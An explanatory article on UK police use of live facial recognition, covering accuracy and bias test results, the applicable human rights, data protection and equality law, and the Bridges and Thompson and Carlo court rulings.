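# Courts and Existing Regulators versus Police Live Facial Recognition

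## How live facial recognition works and which laws already applied to it

Facial recognition software compares images of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Police use it to look for particular people in a crowd and to identify unknown faces. In Britain, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, has used live facial recognition since 2016 and made it a regular tool in January 2020, but the Home Office, the interior ministry, did not open a consultation on a dedicated legal framework until December 2025. People who objected in the meantime had to rely on older laws, and courts and regulators had to decide how rules on human rights, data protection and equality applied to a camera van in a shopping street. Similar disputes arose in other countries, over private companies' use of the technology as well as police use.

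Police use facial recognition in three ways, which the Home Office (2025) describes in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. Live facial recognition compares the faces of everyone who passes a camera, in real time, with a watchlist, the set of faces the system looks for in one deployment. Ten forces in England and Wales had used it by December 2025. Retrospective facial recognition takes a stored image of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's CCTV, and searches a database of custody photographs. Police run more than 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database. In operator-initiated facial recognition, which only two forces were using, an officer photographs a person with a phone and searches the image at once.

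Retrospective and live facial recognition go wrong in different ways. Mansfield (2023) explains in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* that a retrospective search returns a ranked list of the most similar faces with no minimum score, so it can return candidates even when the person sought is not in the database. A live system issues an alert only when a score is high enough. It also processes the face of every passer-by, nearly all of whom are of no interest to the police, which is why most of the British litigation has been about live use.

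### From camera to officer

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) drew on the Met's written policy to describe what happens when a person walks past a police van using live facial recognition in London. Neither side disputed their account.

Before a deployment, officers load a watchlist, and the software turns each photograph on it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. When a passer-by enters the "zone of recognition", the area in which the camera can produce reliable images, the software first has to find their face in the video. This zone is usually smaller than the camera's field of view. The software may never get a usable image if the person is too far away, has turned aside or is walking behind someone taller.

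If it does, it makes a template of her face, compares it with every template on the watchlist, and gives each comparison a similarity score. The police have set a threshold score for reporting a match. If none of her scores reaches it, the system deletes her template immediately and blurs her face on the officers' screen. If one does, the system alerts officers and shows them the two images. A trained officer decides whether the match is plausible and whether to approach her. But the Met may keep the video for up to 31 days, and must delete the watchlist within 24 hours.

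### Two ways to count errors

The most widely cited accuracy figures come from Mansfield's test, which the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, carried out for the Met and South Wales Police. In July and August 2022, the testers sent about 400 recruits, mostly actors and extras and some police cadets, through five real deployments in London and Cardiff, and later replayed the video against test watchlists. Because they knew who each recruit was and when they had walked past, the testers could count both the faces the software missed and those it misidentified, which nobody can do with an ordinary crowd.

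At its default threshold of 0.6, the software detected 89% of the people on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, it would wrongly match about 1 face in 6,000 to someone on the list. Mansfield estimated this false alert rate from a test with 178,000 images, which produced twelve false alerts in some 4,000 walks, by scaling the rate down in proportion to the size of the list. The same method gives a rate of 1 in 60,000 for a list of 1,000 images.

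Suppose that 100,000 people walk past and 20 of them are on a 10,000-image watchlist. The system finds 89% of the 20, about 18, and misses two. Of the other 99,980, one in 6,000 sets off a false alert, which makes about 17. The system has therefore falsely flagged about 0.017% of the faces it scanned, which is the figure relevant to a passer-by concerned about her own risk. But nearly half of its alerts are false, which matters more to an officer deciding how far to trust one.

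More generally, if N people pass by, n of them on the watchlist, and the system has a detection rate d and a false alert rate f, the share of alerts that are false is f(N − n) / (dn + f(N − n)). This share depends heavily on n, which is determined by the street and the watchlist, not the quality of the software. If 200 people in the crowd were on the watchlist instead of 20, under a tenth of the alerts would be false; with two, about nine in ten would be.

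Two London pilots show how much the false alert rate per face scanned can differ from the rate per alert. British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at railway stations by June 2026, with no correct alerts and one false one, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that by September the total had passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and with no arrests resulting directly from the technology. In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police ran fixed cameras for six months from October 2025. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* gives 470,000 faces scanned and one false alert there, and the force's own *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial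 recognition pilot* counts more than 170 arrests. The two pilots had almost the same false alert rate per face, but the only station alert by June was false, while very few of the Croydon alerts were.

The Met's yearly figures look much better than the worked example. Between September 2024 and September 2025 it made 203 deployments, which produced 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests, as Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, sets out. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025) counts ten false alerts among more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. That is about one false alert in every 200 alerts. At 1 in 6,000 faces there would have been some 500 of them. (A later statement, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives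 12 false alerts in "last year alone", again from over three million faces.)

Part of the explanation is that the Met's cameras scanned more people the police were looking for, producing nearly 70 correct alerts per 100,000 faces, compared with 18 in the example. The threshold probably explains more. Jacques reports that the Met uses a minimum of 0.6 and typically 0.64. Mansfield recorded no false alerts at 0.64, even against the list of 178,000, but he could conclude only that the true rate on an operational list was below about 1 in 25,000. The Met's figure of roughly 1 in 300,000 is consistent with his result, but his test was too small to confirm it.

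The Met's count also cannot include people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed, because nobody knows who they were. It depends on officers to establish which alerts were wrong, and they do not stop everyone the system flags. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), for example, has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed alerts. More than half of the Met's correct alerts did not lead to an arrest, partly because its watchlists include people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop only to check that they are complying.

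### What the threshold changes

The newest published test of a live system is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026). The laboratory used the same 2022 recordings but tested a different company's software, which scores faces on a different scale. At a threshold of 55 and with a watchlist of 18,000 images, the software detected 89% of listed people and raised a false alert for 1 face in 5,700. That is close to the 2023 result, although the new watchlist was nearly twice as long. The table applies the laboratory's rates for the 18,000-image watchlist to the same crowd of 100,000 people, 20 of whom are sought.

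| Threshold | Detection rate | False alert rate | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 19 | 120 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 18 | 53 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 18 | 18 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 17 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 misses one or two more of the sought people but prevents false alerts for about 115 others. On these numbers a high threshold looks like an easy choice, although a force searching for a suspected terrorist might reasonably prefer a lower one.

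The threshold also affects who gets the false alerts. At 45, against the full test list of 180,000 images, Black participants set off false alerts on 3.5% of their walks, Asian participants on 0.7% and White participants on 0.1%. For Black women the figure was 5%. With the older software at its lowest tested setting, 0.56, Mansfield found that 22 of the 33 people with at least one false alert were Black, though Black participants made only 29% of the walks. He recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above. A higher threshold helps because the software tends to give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people when they are Black. A low threshold turns many of those scores into false alerts, and raising it above nearly all of them removes both the errors and the disparity.

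The National Physical Laboratory judged the Corsight software equitable at thresholds of 55 and above. At a threshold of 50 with a watchlist of 18,000 images, it judged the software not equitable, because the estimated false positive rate for Black women (0.27%) was worse than the limit of 1 in 1,000 that police guidance suggests for most operations. With 1,800 images at the same threshold, the software passed. The result therefore depends on the threshold and watchlist as well as the software, so an officer can make the same software inequitable by changing a setting.

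The finding is also weaker than it sounds. At 55, the test produced seven false alerts, set off by three people, which the laboratory says is too few to reveal a difference between groups. Its figures imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven, on half of her ten walks. Someone who resembles a face on the list can expect to be flagged repeatedly, and an average over all passers-by hides this.

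The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten people whom the Met's cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. Big Brother Watch called this disturbing. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the Met is right depends on how many of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were, and false alerts fell on passers-by at random, eight or more of the ten would be Black about one time in 18. If three in ten were, this would happen about one time in 630. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation only if the crowds were largely Black. The make-up of the watchlist could also have contributed, since it affects which groups the system confuses.

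### The law already in force

In the first case on live facial recognition, brought against South Wales Police, the Divisional Court held in 2019 that officers' common law duty to prevent and detect crime gave them sufficient power to use it without a new statute. Police need specific authority from Parliament to take fingerprints or a DNA swab, but the court did not regard a camera as physically intrusive in that way. Any limits had to come from more general law, which the Home Office describes as a "patchwork". It says a Croydon resident who wanted to understand the legal basis for the cameras on the high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the local force's policy, legal documents and impact assessments.

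**Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights** protects private and family life. The Convention binds 46 states, and in Britain the Human Rights Act 1998 lets domestic courts apply it. The Divisional Court held that live facial recognition interferes with this right because it extracts biometric data from each face, even if it discards the data a moment later. Photographing someone in a public street does not by itself interfere with the right. Police who use live facial recognition must therefore meet two requirements. One is that the interference be "in accordance with the law", meaning that it rests on rules that people can find and understand, and that are clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. A published police policy can supply such rules. The rules must not leave a power "in practice dependent on the will of those who apply it", a phrase Holgate and Farbey take from the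 Supreme Court. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a British counter-terrorism stop-and-search power that officers could use on a hunch. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court accepted a stop-and-search power aimed at knife crime that required evidence for a reasonable belief, a defined area, a time limit and a written record.

The interference must also be proportionate, meaning no greater than its aim justifies. Judges ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure serves it, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, and whether the result strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. A measure can fail this test even if the rule behind it is clear. Only a victim, meaning someone the measure directly affects or is likely to affect, can bring the claim. A British court can declare the conduct unlawful, set a policy aside and award damages.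 A claimant who loses in the British courts can go on to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the state.

These claims usually reach an English court through **judicial review**. Anyone with a sufficient interest in a public body's decision can apply, normally within three months, but needs the court's permission to proceed. The judges can quash the decision, order the body to act or to stop, or declare what the law is. They check whether the body acted lawfully, not whether its policy is wise, and Holgate and Farbey open their judgment by stressing that they were not deciding the merits of facial recognition. A force that loses can write a better policy and carry on. Judges tend to work from written statements and seldom hear witnesses, so the procedure is poorly suited to disputes about a system's accuracy.

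**Data protection law** governs what organisations do with personal information, and treats biometric data that identify a person as especially sensitive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version after Brexit, applies to companies and most public bodies. Police work falls under parallel rules, which in the UK are in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018. These rules allow sensitive processing without consent only where it is strictly necessary. Before any high-risk use, an organisation must write a data protection impact assessment describing the processing, the risks to people and the measures to address those risks. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts. Anyone whose data are involved can complain to the national data protection authority, in the UK the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO),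 or sue for compensation. The authority can also act without a complaint. It can order an organisation to change or stop its processing, and can fine it up to £17.5 million in the UK or €20 million in the EU, or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is more.

**The public sector equality duty**, in the Equality Act 2010, requires British public bodies to consider in advance whether a policy may discriminate. A police force must therefore find out whether its software makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and keep checking. After tests revealed bias in the software behind the national retrospective search tool, police chiefs updated their equality assessments and ministers asked the police inspectorate to investigate, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. Anyone affected by a policy can enforce the duty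 through judicial review. A court can quash a decision made without proper thought, but it cannot award damages for the breach. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog, can also assess a body and serve it with a compliance notice. The duty concerns how a body reaches its decision, so a force that has properly considered a disparity may lawfully go ahead despite it, unless the result is itself discrimination. A supermarket using the same software has no duty to investigate, although it too must not discriminate against its customers.

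## Bridges v South Wales Police: the first ruling

South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017, with Home Office funding, as the lead force for national trials. By April 2019 it had used the technology at about 50 events, including the Champions League final, rugby internationals and an Elvis Presley festival. Haddon-Cave and Swift (2019), in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, estimated that the cameras had scanned around 500,000 faces, counting some people more than once. Counsel told the two judges that no court in the world had considered the technology before.

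Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner and former councillor who lives in Cardiff, brought the claim with the support of the campaign group Liberty. He objected to the police trial of live facial recognition as a whole and to the use of the technology on two specific days.

On 21 December 2017 a marked police van stood in Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff, from 8 am to 4 pm. Its watchlists held 919 people: one suspect in a serious crime, 382 people with outstanding warrants, and 536 others who were in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The system raised ten alerts, of which eight were correct and led to two arrests. The other two were false, and officers did not intervene in one of them. Bridges said that he came within ten feet of the van and had seen no sign about facial recognition before then.

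On 27 March 2018 the force pointed its cameras at the entrance to Cardiff's Motorpoint Arena, which was hosting an arms fair. Protesters at earlier fairs had caused damage and made two hoax bomb calls. The watchlists held 514 people, six of whom the police had arrested at the previous year's event. The system's only alert correctly identified one of those six, a woman with a suspended sentence for a false bomb report. Officers told the event commander and took no further action. Bridges was at the protest outside, 25 to 30 metres from the van and at one point closer.

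Nobody could prove that the cameras had captured Bridges on either day. To protect privacy, the force deleted unmatched faces at once and the video after 31 days, which removed the evidence that he was a victim. It also did not routinely count the faces it scanned. The force accepted that it had recorded him, because both sides wanted a ruling before any national roll-out. Haddon-Cave and Swift said they would have let him sue without that concession, since he had been close enough to the cameras to reasonably fear that they had scanned him.

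### Why the claim failed in 2019

Bridges won some points that mattered later. The judges accepted that even a momentary scan interferes with private life. They also rejected the force's argument that it was processing personal data only about people on the watchlist, whom it could name. They reasoned that a facial template is personal data even without a name, because it singles out one person from everyone else. The force therefore owed data protection duties to every shopper it scanned in Queen Street, as well as to the 919 people on the watchlist.

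But the judges thought the existing rules were good enough. They identified three layers: the Data Protection Act, the government's Surveillance Camera Code (twelve general principles that police must take into account), and the force's own policies. Bridges wanted rules on when and where police could use the cameras, and would have limited watchlists to "serious criminals at large". The Information Commissioner, who intervened in the case, did not ask for that limit, but she wanted the law to specify who could be on a watchlist and someone independent to authorise each use. Haddon-Cave and Swift thought it neither necessary nor practical for legislation to be so detailed. They also made some allowance because the force was still running a trial and might improve its policies.

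The judges found the two deployments proportionate. Each had covered a small area for a limited time, with public notice. Nobody had been wrongly arrested, and the trial as a whole had led to arrests or other outcomes in 37 cases where existing methods had failed to find the person. Any effect on Bridges was limited to a computer processing his face and discarding the result. When he complained that the watchlists went well beyond serious crime, they answered that this made no difference to him because the cameras would have scanned him anyway.

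They dismissed the equality claim too, saying that it had "an air of unreality" because there was no firm evidence that the software discriminated.

### Who and where

Bridges appealed on five grounds. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal unanimously ruled in his favour on three of them in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*.

Bridges's central argument was that the use of the cameras was not in accordance with the law. The force relied on *Catt*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court accepted that general data protection law and police guidance were enough to control a police database on protesters. (The European Court of Human Rights later found that keeping Mr Catt's data was disproportionate, but it did not decide whether the legal framework was adequate.) Bridges relied on *S v United Kingdom*, in which the European court ruled against Britain's indefinite retention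 of fingerprints and DNA from people who had not been convicted.

The judges placed live facial recognition somewhere between the two. Both sides accepted that a more intrusive measure needs more precise law behind it, so the question was how intrusive this one was. The force compared it to ordinary photography or CCTV. The judges disagreed, because the technology was new and automated, used data that the law classes as sensitive, and captured large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police.

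They then looked for a rule on who could go on a watchlist. In one assessment the force had listed suspects, people with outstanding warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The last category could cover anyone the police were interested in. A later assessment left it out, which made the position less clear. The force's operating procedure capped a watchlist at 2,000 images, ordinarily excluded children and required officers to record their reasons for including someone, but it did not settle who was eligible.

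There was even less guidance on where the cameras could go. The force generally chose places where it could scan the most faces. Its counsel could not find a rule limiting that choice. He could only point to a statement that the force had tried the system at "all event types", which did not restrict future use. The judges said it would have helped, for example, to require officers to have reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be at the location. They added that a proper answer to the "who" question might often answer the "where" question, since the police would go where the people on the list were likely to be.

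This reasoning lets a passer-by challenge a watchlist he is not on. If officers can put anyone on a list and take the van anywhere, they can scan anyone at any time, which is the sort of arbitrary power the legality requirement is meant to prevent. Haddon-Cave and Swift had thought the make-up of the list irrelevant to Bridges, which would be right if the only question were what happened to his face.

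The Court of Appeal also made no allowance for the fact that the police were testing a new technology. An interference with a right is either in accordance with the law or it is not. The judges considered only the use before them, not what might happen if someone connected the country's CCTV network to the software. They held that published local policies, written by the police, could supply the missing rules without an Act of Parliament. They expected those policies to require the system to delete unmatched faces automatically and almost instantly, whereas the force's policy had only described this as its practice.

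The data protection impact assessment failed as a consequence. The Information Commissioner had criticised it at length, arguing among other things that it neglected the risks of false alerts and of racial and gender bias. The judges thought some of the criticisms unfair and others outside the scope of the appeal. They objected that the assessment assumed the force was complying with Article 8. Because the force was not, the assessment had failed to address the resulting risks properly or to set out how the force would deal with them. The ruling leaves open how thorough an assessment has to be, including whether much the same analysis of false alerts and bias would have been enough if the force had had a clear policy on who could be put on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used.

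Bridges lost on a narrower data protection ground, about a separate document that police must have before they process sensitive data. Both deployments took place before that requirement took effect in May 2018. The Commissioner had considered the force's later document just about sufficient, and the force had since revised it to follow her guidance, so the judges saw no need to rule on the old version.

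### Can a small intrusion add up?

Bridges also lost on proportionality. The judges did not strictly need to decide this, because an interference that is not in accordance with the law is already unlawful, but they had heard full argument on it and chose to answer.

Bridges argued on appeal that the 2019 judges had weighed the benefits of the cameras against the effect on him alone, when they should have included everyone who had walked past. The Court of Appeal replied that his case was about the use of the technology on him on two particular days. It said that counting everyone might be right in a challenge to a general policy or a statute. In any event, the court said, the effect on each of the other passers-by was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and many negligible effects did not make a weighty one because the balance was "not a question of simple multiplication".

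By the force's own figures, it scanned half a million faces over 50 deployments, an average of 10,000 per deployment. If Queen Street was typical, the police scanned about 10,000 faces there to make two arrests. Under the court's approach, a judge weighs the arrests and the hoped-for benefits to the whole community against one man's momentary scan, so the result would be the same whether the van had scanned a hundred people or a million.

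That seems lopsided, since the benefits are added up across the public and the harms are not. But nobody knows how much weight to give one discarded scan, and even a tiny guess, multiplied across a large enough crowd, would outweigh any number of arrests. A stronger argument for Bridges might have been that scale changes the kind of harm. Someone who expects the police to scan her at every demonstration may stop going, which is a different harm from 10,000 people each losing a moment's privacy. Bridges originally included a claim about freedom of expression and assembly, but he dropped it before the first hearing.

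The judges did give weight to numbers elsewhere, citing the mass capture of people of no interest to the police as one reason for requiring more precise rules. So under *Bridges* the size of the crowd affects how precise the rules must be, but not whether a particular deployment strikes a fair balance. The point about fair balance is less secure, because the outcome did not depend on it and the judges left room for a different approach to a general policy.

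### Software that the force had not checked

The equality ruling has the widest reach, because it applies to any British public body that buys software it cannot inspect. Parliament created the forerunner of the public sector equality duty after the 1999 inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism in the police. Drawing on that history, the judges said the duty was meant to make public bodies think about whether an apparently neutral policy might affect some groups more than others.

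Bridges argued that the force had never found out whether the software was biased, not that it was. The force had written an "initial" equality assessment in April 2017 and none after that. Haddon-Cave and Swift had excused this because the force had no particular reason to suspect a problem. The Court of Appeal thought this reasoning was backwards, since the equality duty exists so that a body does not overlook things it has no reason to suspect. A body that lacks the relevant information must take reasonable steps to get it.

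The force pointed out that its officers never acted on an alert alone, since at least two people, one of them a police officer, had to agree before anyone approached a member of the public. The judges did not think this safeguard was enough. People also misidentify strangers, which is why criminal courts warn juries about eyewitness evidence. The force also cannot learn from checking individual alerts whether the software produces more of them for some groups.

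The force also had some statistics. A police constable, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed 290 alerts from about a year of deployments.

| | Alerts | Correct | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

Edgell attributed part of the difference to two women on the watchlists whose faces were so generic that they matched many others. People the police classed as "white north European" accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones. Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias.

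He knew only who had set off an alert. The system had deleted everyone else's data, so he did not know how many men and women, or how many people of each race, had walked past without setting one off. He could therefore work out what share of alerts was false, but not what share of the faces scanned was wrongly flagged. If half the people in the crowds were women, the table's 84 false alerts for women and 124 for men would mean that the software wrongly flagged women about a third less often than men. If three-quarters of the people at those rugby matches and concerts were men, the same figures would mean that it wrongly flagged women twice as often as men.

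Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who gave evidence for Bridges, explained that a facial recognition system's accuracy depends heavily on the images its developers train it on. If they include too few faces from one group, the system may make more errors about that group. The force did not know what was in the training data, so in his view it could not tell whether the software was biased. Paul Roberts ran the facial recognition business at the software's supplier, a subsidiary of the Japanese company NEC. He replied that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but he would not release the exact make-up because it was commercially sensitive. Jain answered that these assurances were not enough to rule out bias, though he accepted that without the data he could not say that the software was biased either.

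The judges declined to choose between the experts, because that is not their job in a judicial review. They did not need to, because the force had never checked, either itself or through anyone independent, whether the software had an unacceptable bias. It had obtained Roberts's statement only to answer the lawsuit. The supplier's wish for secrecy might be understandable, but it did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty. The fact that this was a trial was no excuse either. If anything, the judges said, a trial was when the force most needed to collect such information.

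If a supplier cites trade secrecy and refuses to answer a public body's questions about bias, the public body must still take any other reasonable steps to find out. The judges did not say what should happen if no such steps were available. They did not order the supplier to disclose anything, and they required the force only to do what it reasonably could to check for bias, not to ensure that the software had none.

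In practice the force could do this without seeing the training data. The National Physical Laboratory's 2022 tests with recruits measured the software's error rates for each group directly. For the equality duty, this is probably better evidence than the training data, because balanced training images do not guarantee equal error rates. But a test covers only one version of the software. Roberts said that NEC typically released a new version every year, with additional training. Because the duty is a continuing one, a force that installs an update cannot safely rely on a test of the previous version.

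### What happened next

Bridges had asked for declarations and damages. By the end of the appeal both sides agreed that a declaration would be enough, and the court adopted the force's wording. It declared that the use of live facial recognition on the two days, and since then "on an ongoing basis", had not been in accordance with the law, that the impact assessment was deficient as a result, and that the force had breached the equality duty. The court did not order the force to stop using the cameras. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) records that the force would not appeal.

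South Wales Police paused its live deployments, and other bodies issued guidance to fill the gaps. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner, a regulator without enforcement powers, published guidance in late 2020. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published national guidance in March 2022.

The College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022) allows police to put several groups on a watchlist: people wanted by the courts, people they reasonably suspect have committed or are about to commit an offence, people whose presence would breach bail or a court order, missing people at increased risk, and people who present a risk of harm to themselves or others. Police may also, as an exception, include victims, possible witnesses and close associates of someone they want to find. An officer adding someone from this second group must explain in writing why it is necessary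 and consider less intrusive methods. The College's example is a knife attack where the only video shows the faces of bystanders.

Fraser Sampson, by then the commissioner responsible for surveillance cameras, welcomed the guidance in general but called the plan to search for potential witnesses a "somewhat sinister development" (Jacques, 2022, *‘Clear and comprehensive’ guidance on LFR should be commended despite concerns*). This category would nonetheless be easier to defend under *Bridges* than "other persons where intelligence is required", because the Court of Appeal had asked the police to say clearly who could be on a watchlist, not to keep the list short.

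The College of Policing's *Where* tells the authorising officer to consider how much privacy people expect in a place, and whether the police could achieve the same aim somewhere else. It names hospitals, places of worship, polling stations, schools and demonstrations as sensitive but rules none of them out. An officer with sufficient reasons could scan the arms fair protest again.

South Wales Police returned to Cardiff city centre for a trial deployment on 19 March 2022 (Jacques, 2022, *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*), three days before the College published its guidance. Full use had to wait for the laboratory's bias results. When they came out in April 2023, two years and eight months after the ruling, the force announced that it would bring the cameras back (ITV, 2023, *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras*).

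### A real constraint or a drafting lesson?

The police presented the ruling as a matter of detail. An assistant chief constable told Jacques that nothing in it had "fundamentally undermined" the technology. The force's barristers, Jason Beer and Francesca Whitelaw, wrote in 5 Essex's *Facing up to the Future* (2022) that, from a police perspective, it was "welcome" that the necessary changes could come through police policy instead of primary legislation.

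The 2022 guidance would allow every category of person on the original Queen Street list. The 382 people with outstanding warrants would qualify because the courts want them, and the other 537 would qualify as suspects. Officers would have to review the list beforehand, tie it to an intelligence case and make sure that it was not excessive, and they might struggle to justify including every suspect in the area. But the same van could scan the same shoppers against a similar list, and the Court of Appeal had already said that the effect on each of them was negligible.

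The ruling may also have taken pressure off Parliament. If the judges had held that only a statute could authorise police to use live facial recognition, ministers would have had to legislate or give up the technology. Ministers announced dedicated laws only in November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). By then South Wales Police, which had lost the case, was helping other forces to start. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath for 25 November, using South Wales Police's equipment and expertise.

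One sign that Bridges imposed a real constraint is that South Wales Police, which had been scanning crowds about twice a month, stopped regular use for more than two and a half years, although the pandemic would have emptied the stadiums for part of that time anyway. Its officers had also been able to add anyone of interest to a watchlist without breaking a rule. Now there are published categories of people who can be added, and a court can hold a force to its own policy.

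The testing is the better evidence for this view. Before the ruling, the force's knowledge of bias came only from a constable's review of 290 alerts. Afterwards it had error rates by race and sex from a controlled test, and a recommended minimum threshold based on them. Big Brother Watch, however, told ITV that the same results confirmed significant race and sex biases, which police could only mitigate through settings, and that forces should not be using the technology at all. But its argument also relied on findings that might not exist without the equality ruling.

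The police view seems mostly right about "who" and "where". The defect was in the wording of the policies, the police were free to choose the new wording, and the High Court's 2026 approval of the Met's more detailed policy suggests that rewording can be enough. The police view is much less convincing about equality, because redrafting could not have produced the test results, which might have been bad. The equality duty would still have allowed the force to go ahead after considering a bad result, but the force would have known which groups its software got wrong and would probably have had to explain this in public.

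Testing the software does not, however, show whether officers use it fairly. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, gives figures for the force's operator-initiated scans, in which an officer chooses whom to photograph. In 2025 people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those selected, compared with 11% of people arrested in the area and about 7% of its population. The force said that the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach. Software with identical error rates for every group would not close this gap, because officers choose whom to scan before the software compares any faces.

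## Thompson and Carlo v Metropolitan Police: a detailed policy upheld

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black Londoner, walked past the Met's facial recognition cameras near London Bridge station. He was going home from a shift with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that patrols the streets to keep young people away from violence. The system matched him to his brother, and officers stopped him. His brother was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest for breaching bail in a case where he was accused of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

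Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after checking his brother's details on the police national computer. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* adds that they inspected him for scars and tattoos and held him for over 20 minutes. The group's earlier *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* gives the time as almost 30 minutes.

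Thompson blames "flawed technology", but brothers often look very alike, and a threshold higher than the 0.6 the Met was using at the time might have prevented the alert. The Met has used 0.64 since July 2024.

Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who had seen the stop. They argued that the Met's policy put too few limits on who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go, the two faults the Court of Appeal had found in South Wales. The Met accepted that some passages were unclear and could look more permissive than it intended, and asked for the case to be paused while it reviewed the policy. It published a new policy on 11 September 2024. The Met had decided on a review in March, ten weeks before the claim began, though Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with the change.

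The claimants then dropped their challenge to the old policy, and the Met paid Thompson a settlement. They started a new challenge to the September policy, which the High Court heard in January 2026 and dismissed on 21 April. As a result, no court has ruled on whether the police acted lawfully when they stopped Thompson.

### What the policy allows

The new policy allows the Met to use live facial recognition in only three situations. The first is at a "hotspot" for crime or missing persons. The second is to protect critical national infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence points to a likely threat to public safety; the Met used it this way at Heathrow Airport and the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025. The third is where specific intelligence suggests that a particular person eligible for a watchlist will be present.

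Most of the argument in court was about crime hotspots. An officer who wants the cameras at one must apply in writing and identify the main types of crime there, such as theft or violence. A senior "authorising officer" has to approve that list of crimes, because it helps determine who can be on the watchlist. There are five eligible groups:

- people the local command unit is looking for, on reasonable suspicion of one of the approved types of crime
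- people under court orders connected with those types of crime
- people suspected of serious crime
- people wanted by the courts
- offenders, many of them violent or sexual, whom several agencies supervise jointly to protect the public

Only the first two groups need a connection to the hotspot. The Met can put the other three on a hotspot watchlist anywhere in London.

Under its new policy, the Met can still list a victim of serious crime, or a vulnerable person who needs help, if specific intelligence suggests that they will be in the area. Big Brother Watch says that the policy removed broad categories covering victims, people at risk of harm and associates of people on the list, but this is not quite right for victims and people at risk.

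The authorising officer must also decide whether the deployment is proportionate, and must refuse it if it fails any of three tests. The deployment must be likely to achieve its policing aim, and there must be no less intrusive way to do so. It must also strike a fair balance between its benefits and its effect on people's rights. In judging that balance, the officer must consider whether the cameras would be near somewhere sensitive, such as a clinic or a place of worship.

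The third step goes further than the law seems to require. Under the policy, the more people a deployment affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate. The Met's officers therefore have to give weight to the number of people affected, which judges might ignore because the Court of Appeal in *Bridges* refused to add up the small effects on individual passers-by.

During a deployment, one commander is responsible for keeping it within its authorisation and can stop it at any time. The Met normally has to announce deployments in advance and put up signs. Under the policy, officers are expected to approach most people the system flags, but should not detain, search or arrest anyone because of an alert alone. Everyone who authorises or supervises deployments works for the Met. In *Bridges*, the Information Commissioner had wanted someone independent to authorise each use, but Holgate and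 Farbey did not require this.

### How a street becomes a crime hotspot

The policy defines a crime hotspot as an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met director responsible for facial recognition, explained in a witness statement how the force identifies these areas.

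The Met lays a fixed grid of hexagons over London. Each hexagon has sides 200 metres long and covers about ten hectares. Analysts score each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes caused, and the number of days on which crime occurred. They then adjust the score to account for the surrounding hexagons, so that a cluster of robberies just over a boundary still counts. The cameras can go in a hotspot or on a route into it, up to about 300 metres away.

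Because the test is relative, a quarter of each command area will always qualify, however safe the area is. If crime halved everywhere in London, the Met would have just as many hotspots. A street in a quiet suburb can also qualify while a street in central London with more crime does not.

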